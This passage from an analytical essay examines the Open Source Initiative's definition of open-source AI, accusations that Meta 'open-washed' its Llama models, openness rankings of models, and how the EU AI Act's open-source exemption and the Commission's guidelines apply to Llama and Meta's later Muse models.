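The OSI had named in advance the models it hoped to keep out, so their failure to meet the definition is weak evidence that it drew the line in the right place, even though it is reasonable to test a definition on cases where one is fairly sure of the answer. Kühn similarly complains that the OSI saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and that this gave too much influence to those who would profit from the label.

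The reviews were also informal. Three of Pythia's four reviewers came from EleutherAI, which built it, and two of Llama 2's four worked for Meta. The LLM360 project certified its own models. Three of the 13 systems under review, Arctic, OpenCV and Viking, do not appear in the published results.

The OSI took this as a reason to keep approving only licences and other legal terms, as it does for software. Only a model's developers can readily list its components and the terms that apply to each, so nobody can certify a system without their help. This is why the OSI insists that the results are not certifications.

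Two years later, Meta's complaint that leading models do not comply with the OSAID still holds. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases with downloadable weights and found that none included the data recipe the OSI asks for. But the best open-weight model came within three points of the leading closed model on a widely used capability index, so developers can now download very strong models.

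Mozilla also describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. A developer can evidently release everything when it wants to and someone else pays for the computing, but few companies are in that position.

### The meetings of autumn 2026

The OSI never presented version 1.0 as final. Maffulli's slides called it "a conversation starter" and proposed collecting the major issues in 2025 and fixing them by the last quarter of 2026. Training data were sure to be among those issues. The OSI's *Open Data and Open Source AI* calls data governance "an unresolved issue", and the OSI had held a workshop on it in Paris less than three weeks before releasing the OSAID. A year after the release, the OSI's board was receiving recommendations for an updated version, according to All Things Open's *12 Months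 After OSAID v.1* (2025).

In autumn 2026 the OSI began its Open Source AI Salons. It planned them as small discussions in which people from universities, companies, governments, civil society and the open-source community would examine the OSAID's effects and identify where they agree and disagree. It held the first in Raleigh on 21 October, just after the conference where it had released the OSAID two years earlier, and scheduled another in Barcelona for 27 October.

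The talks follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This may encourage company lawyers to speak more freely than they did in the public drafting process, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whose objections shape the next version. At the start of December, version 1.0 was still in force.

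## Open-washing and what depends on the label

The dispute between Meta and the OSI over the term "open source" matters because the label attracts developers and press coverage, and in the European Union it can reduce a company's legal duties. Critics therefore accuse Meta of open-washing, which is a more serious charge than using a term loosely.

### What counts as open-washing

Definitions of open-washing vary. Liesenfeld (2024), in *Towards meaningful open AI*, describes it as using terms like "open" and "open source" for marketing. In a statement to Euronews (2024), three Mozilla representatives applied the term to companies that promote non-open models as leading open-source options without contributing to the commons. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that companies market systems as open in order to influence policymakers, regulators and consumers, while withholding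 components that outsiders would need to examine or reuse those systems.

These accounts of open-washing combine up to three elements: a false or inflated description, a benefit the company gains from it, and an intention to mislead. Not every account requires intent, so two people can agree on what Meta did and still disagree about whether it was open-washing.

The open-washing charge that the OSI makes against Meta also depends on the standard of openness. *MusGO* (2025), a framework for assessing music-generating models, records that advocates of open data sometimes make the same charge against the OSAID itself, because it does not require developers to share their training data.

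### The accusations by Maffulli and Mozilla

Stefano Maffulli, then head of the OSI, made the accusation most forcefully. In August 2024 he told The Economist that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "is really bullying the industry to follow his lead", and alleged that Meta might be "abusing" the term "open source" to benefit from lighter rules for open-source models. That October the OSI told the Financial Times that Meta was polluting the term and confusing people about which models are open, according to Mobile World Live's *Meta Platforms under fire over open source AI branding*. On the day the OSAID came out, Maffulli told Euronews (2024) that Meta's terms of use and distribution were incompatible with open-source principles.

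Mark Surman, who heads the Mozilla Foundation, told The Economist that imprecise definitions raise the risk of open-washing. He said a watertight definition would let developers use, copy and modify models like Llama without being "at the whim" of Zuckerberg's goodwill. The three Mozilla representatives had been slightly more direct, naming Llama 3 as an "open-ish" model that companies promote as open source.

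Surman's worry turned out to be reasonable, since Meta excluded Europeans from its multimodal models from Llama 3.2 onwards.

### Testing the charge

Meta announced Llama 2 and Llama 3 each as the next generation of its "open source large language model". That description was false under the Open Source Definition because of the licence. Meta did publish the licence, so anyone could read the terms before downloading a model, but that corrected the impression only for people who read them. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, found that mainstream media repeated the claim almost without exception, citing a Wired headline about "Meta's Open Source Llama 3" and a similar one in Fortune.

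That coverage was itself a benefit. The Economist compared Llama's openness to Apple's privacy, as a selling point that sets a product apart from rivals, and reported more than 300 million downloads of Llama models since early 2023. It is hard to say how many of those downloads Meta owed to the label. Most people could use Llama for free, run it on their own machines and adapt it, so many would surely have downloaded it under any description.

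A contributor to *Case-in-Point*, a thread on the OSI's forum, doubted that the label helped Meta's marketing. The contributor argued that the general public hardly knows the term and that people who know free software would not be fooled. Judging by the headlines, this underestimates the audience between those two groups, such as business readers who associate open source with freedom from a single supplier. But the contributor's main point was that Meta stood to gain far more from the label under European law.

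Intent is the hardest element to establish. The OSI objected two days after the release of Llama 2, so Meta knew that the term's steward rejected its usage when it announced Llama 3 in April 2024. This rules out an innocent mistake but doesn't prove that Meta intended to mislead, because it openly argued that the term should mean something else for AI. In *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) discussed a theory that Meta insisted on the label because the EU's AI Act has special rules for open-source models but does not require compliance with the OSI's definition. The theory supplies a motive, but Meta was already using the label in July 2023, a year before the Act became law.

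Meta's promotion of Llama 2 and 3 was open-washing if the term only requires describing a model as more open than it is and benefiting from that description. The case is less certain if the term requires intent, because the public evidence of intent is circumstantial.

### How Llama compares with other models

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, tried to measure the gap between what companies claim and what they release. They selected 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers describe them as open, and judged each system on 14 dimensions. These cover whether components such as data, code and weights are available, how well the system is documented, and on what terms people can access it. A system scores 1 on a dimension if it is open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed, and every dimension counts equally. They included OpenAI's ChatGPT as a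 closed system for comparison.

OLMo, AmberChat and BloomZ, a chat model from the BigScience research project, ranked near the top. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators came with little besides their weights, and the models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. To illustrate the method, the two researchers compared Llama 2 with BloomZ.

| | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
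|---|---|---|
| Source code | For training, fine-tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running it |
| Original training data | Documented in detail | "A new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
| Data for teaching it to follow instructions | Named and described | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
| Weights | Freely available | Available on request, through a form |
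| Peer-reviewed papers | Several | None known |

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that Llama was open-weight at best and closed in almost every other respect, and that Llama 3 was no different. They agree with Meta that openness is a spectrum, but their measurements placed Llama near the closed end.

Some of their scoring choices are debatable. They weight all criteria equally, so a missing peer-reviewed paper lowers a model's score as much as missing weights, although a company that wants to run a model privately needs the weights and can do without the paper. The researchers are also more lenient than the OSI about licences. They accept that BloomZ can substantially claim to be open source, even though the licence for its weights restricts harmful uses. Their results are a better measure of how much a developer discloses than of what users are free to do.

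The researchers have since turned the survey into a public website, the European Open Source AI Index (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld 2025). In July 2025 it ranked almost 100 text models by openness. Llama 4 was 63rd, Llama 3.1 was 67th and Llama 2 was 91st, so Meta's position had improved somewhat. Two models that other developers had built on Llama ranked far higher. OpenChat was 12th, and Tülu, from the Allen Institute for AI, was 16th. Those developers documented their own work much more fully than Meta did, but they could not have built these models without Meta's weights. This is good evidence that Meta gave developers more than its closed rivals did.

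Like Meta, the French company Mistral has been accused of open-washing. Liesenfeld (2025) made the accusation in December 2025, saying that Mistral conflated "open-weight" with "open-source" when it released its Mistral 3 models.

*Open (For Business)* (2023), by David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, examines what openness gives the people who use a model. It considers which of the resources that go into AI, including data, labour, software and computing power, a developer can open to scrutiny, reuse and extension, rather than scoring individual models. It finds that a handful of very open systems allow all three, but that the resources needed to build a large model from scratch, or to run one for many users, remain with those who have a great deal of money, almost always companies.

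On this view, even a fully open Llama would not have made its users independent of large companies. The argument is now weaker for running models than for building them. Meta reports that two Apple desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open, a very large model. A small firm can therefore use such a model in its own office, though it still could not train one or serve millions of customers.

### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

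The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2025 it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 53*, a provider must:

1. keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, for the authorities;
2. give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products;
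3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act exempts providers of models under a free and open-source licence from this duty and the two documentation duties if the model's weights and information about its architecture and use are public. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for everyone, so a company that qualifies for the open-source label must still disclose something about its data.

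The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations) poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a provider above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption is unavailable for the kind of frontier model Meta now competes to build.

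Below the threshold, whether a model qualifies for the exemption depends on the meaning of "free and open-source licence", which was unclear for a year. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the Act, told The Economist that it contained conflicting definitions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warned that this ambiguity invited open-washing, since a company could claim the exemption while giving the public little of value.

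Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had raised a similar concern, arguing that if the licence alone decided a model's status, a company could put its weights under an approved licence, keep everything else secret and still get the benefits. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, they added that a binary definition gives corporate lobbyists "a single pressure point". One participant replied that companies had been invoking degrees of openness for 26 years, as Microsoft did with its Shared Source programme in the early 2000s, because being considered open source is so valuable. Both dangers are real, but a regulator has to decide whether a provider is exempt, so even a score on 14 dimensions needs a cut-off.

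### Llama under the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission (2025), which enforces these duties, published guidelines interpreting them in July 2025. The guidelines require a licence to let people access, use, modify and redistribute a model without payment. Their examples of disqualifying terms include a requirement to obtain additional licensing "if monthly active users exceed a certain number", which describes Llama's user limit almost exactly.

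The Commission tolerates more use restrictions than the OSI does. A licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may include safety terms for applications that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Llama's ban on weapons development could probably pass this test. The ban on operating critical infrastructure is less likely to pass, because it covers harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones.

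| Feature of Llama | Under the OSAID | Under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| User limit | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Acceptable use policy | Not allowed | Allowed in part, for serious risks |
| Exclusion of Europeans from some models | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |
| No full training code | Not allowed | Allowed |
| No detailed description of the data | Not allowed | Allowed, but a public summary is compulsory |

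Excluding Europeans conflicts with the rule that anyone interested must be able to obtain the model freely. A provider that clearly excludes its model from the EU market, including from products sold there, does not count as the provider of the model in those products. Meta's exclusion probably does not go far enough to relieve it of its duties this way, because Meta lets companies elsewhere sell products containing Llama 4 to Europeans.

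Llama therefore fails a test that is easier than the OSI's in several respects. Meta's claim that there is no single definition of open source AI does not help it here, because the Commission has its own definition, which the user limit also violates. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

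So far the practical effect on Llama is small. Meta released every version up to Llama 4 before 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta has therefore benefited little from the legal advantage that critics suspected it of seeking, and the guidelines have largely removed that advantage. Newer models get no grace period, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

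Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify either, because high-earning users need a separate commercial licence. Muse Glimmer, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, could qualify if it poses no systemic risk and Meta publishes the required information about it. It would then be open source under European law without meeting the OSAID, which also requires the training code and information about the training data. To that extent, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's fear was justified.

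### From "open source" to "open-weight"

Meta changed its vocabulary gradually. Euronews reported that when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it called the models "open weight and not open source", after criticism that they did not match the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Initiative reproduces the passage on its website. Meta's developer page, *Build the future of AI*, also describes Scout and Maverick as "the first open-weight natively multimodal models".

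But Reuters' *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4* reported Meta's announcement that the same two models would be open-source software. Later in 2025 Meta sponsored a Linux Foundation study on the economics of open-source AI, and summarised the findings on its website with the phrase "open source AI models, like Llama". ITPro's *Meta faces new 'open washing' accusations with AI whitepaper* quotes Amanda Brock of OpenUK, who considered Llama a "step in the right direction" but objected to this description. She argued that open-washing had become a problem for all of society because the EU and other regulators now attach legal exceptions to the term "open source". Meta was evidently using both labels in 2025, and the Euronews report covers only one of them.

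In April 2026 Meta released the first Muse Spark without making its weights available for download. By early September it had released version 1.3 but had not decided whether to publish its weights, though Constantin reported that Meta still planned to publish those of version 1.2. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Chen (2026) described both the change of policy and its limits in the headline *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

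In its announcement, Meta consistently calls Muse Spark Open an "open-weight" model. It uses "open-source" only once, for Ice Cubes, an unrelated program used in a demonstration. Meta therefore kept the two terms apart as its critics had asked, and Liesenfeld's complaint about Mistral would not apply to this text. The word "Open" in the product's name might still mislead a casual reader, but the announcement does mention "limited commercial terms".

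The OSI's influence is only one possible explanation for the change. Euronews linked Meta's wording for Llama 4 to criticism based on the OSI's definition, but Meta kept calling Llama open source after that. By October 2026 there were other possible reasons. The Commission had ruled out user limits, which left Meta with less to gain from the old label, and "open-weight" had become the usual term in a wide public debate about downloadable models.

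The Open Source Initiative (OSI) joined that debate on 16 September 2026 with *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, which welcomes open-weight models as an improvement on closed ones. Users can run them locally for the cost of hardware and electricity, or choose among hosting companies, and can fine-tune them without handing their data to the developer. But it argues that open weights provide only some of the four freedoms, and only partly. Users can modify the model within limits, and without the code and the data, or a description of them, they cannot fully study why it produces a given output.

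The article's example is a study of OLMo in which researchers added new information to the training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They needed the full dataset and the training checkpoints, which an open-weight release does not normally include.

The OSI does not mention Meta in the article, and it explains the difference between open weights and open source almost entirely by which components a developer releases. This explanation leaves out the licence, which was the OSI's first objection to Llama. Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open are both open-weight models, but only Glimmer's licence lets a company of any size build products on the model without asking Meta.
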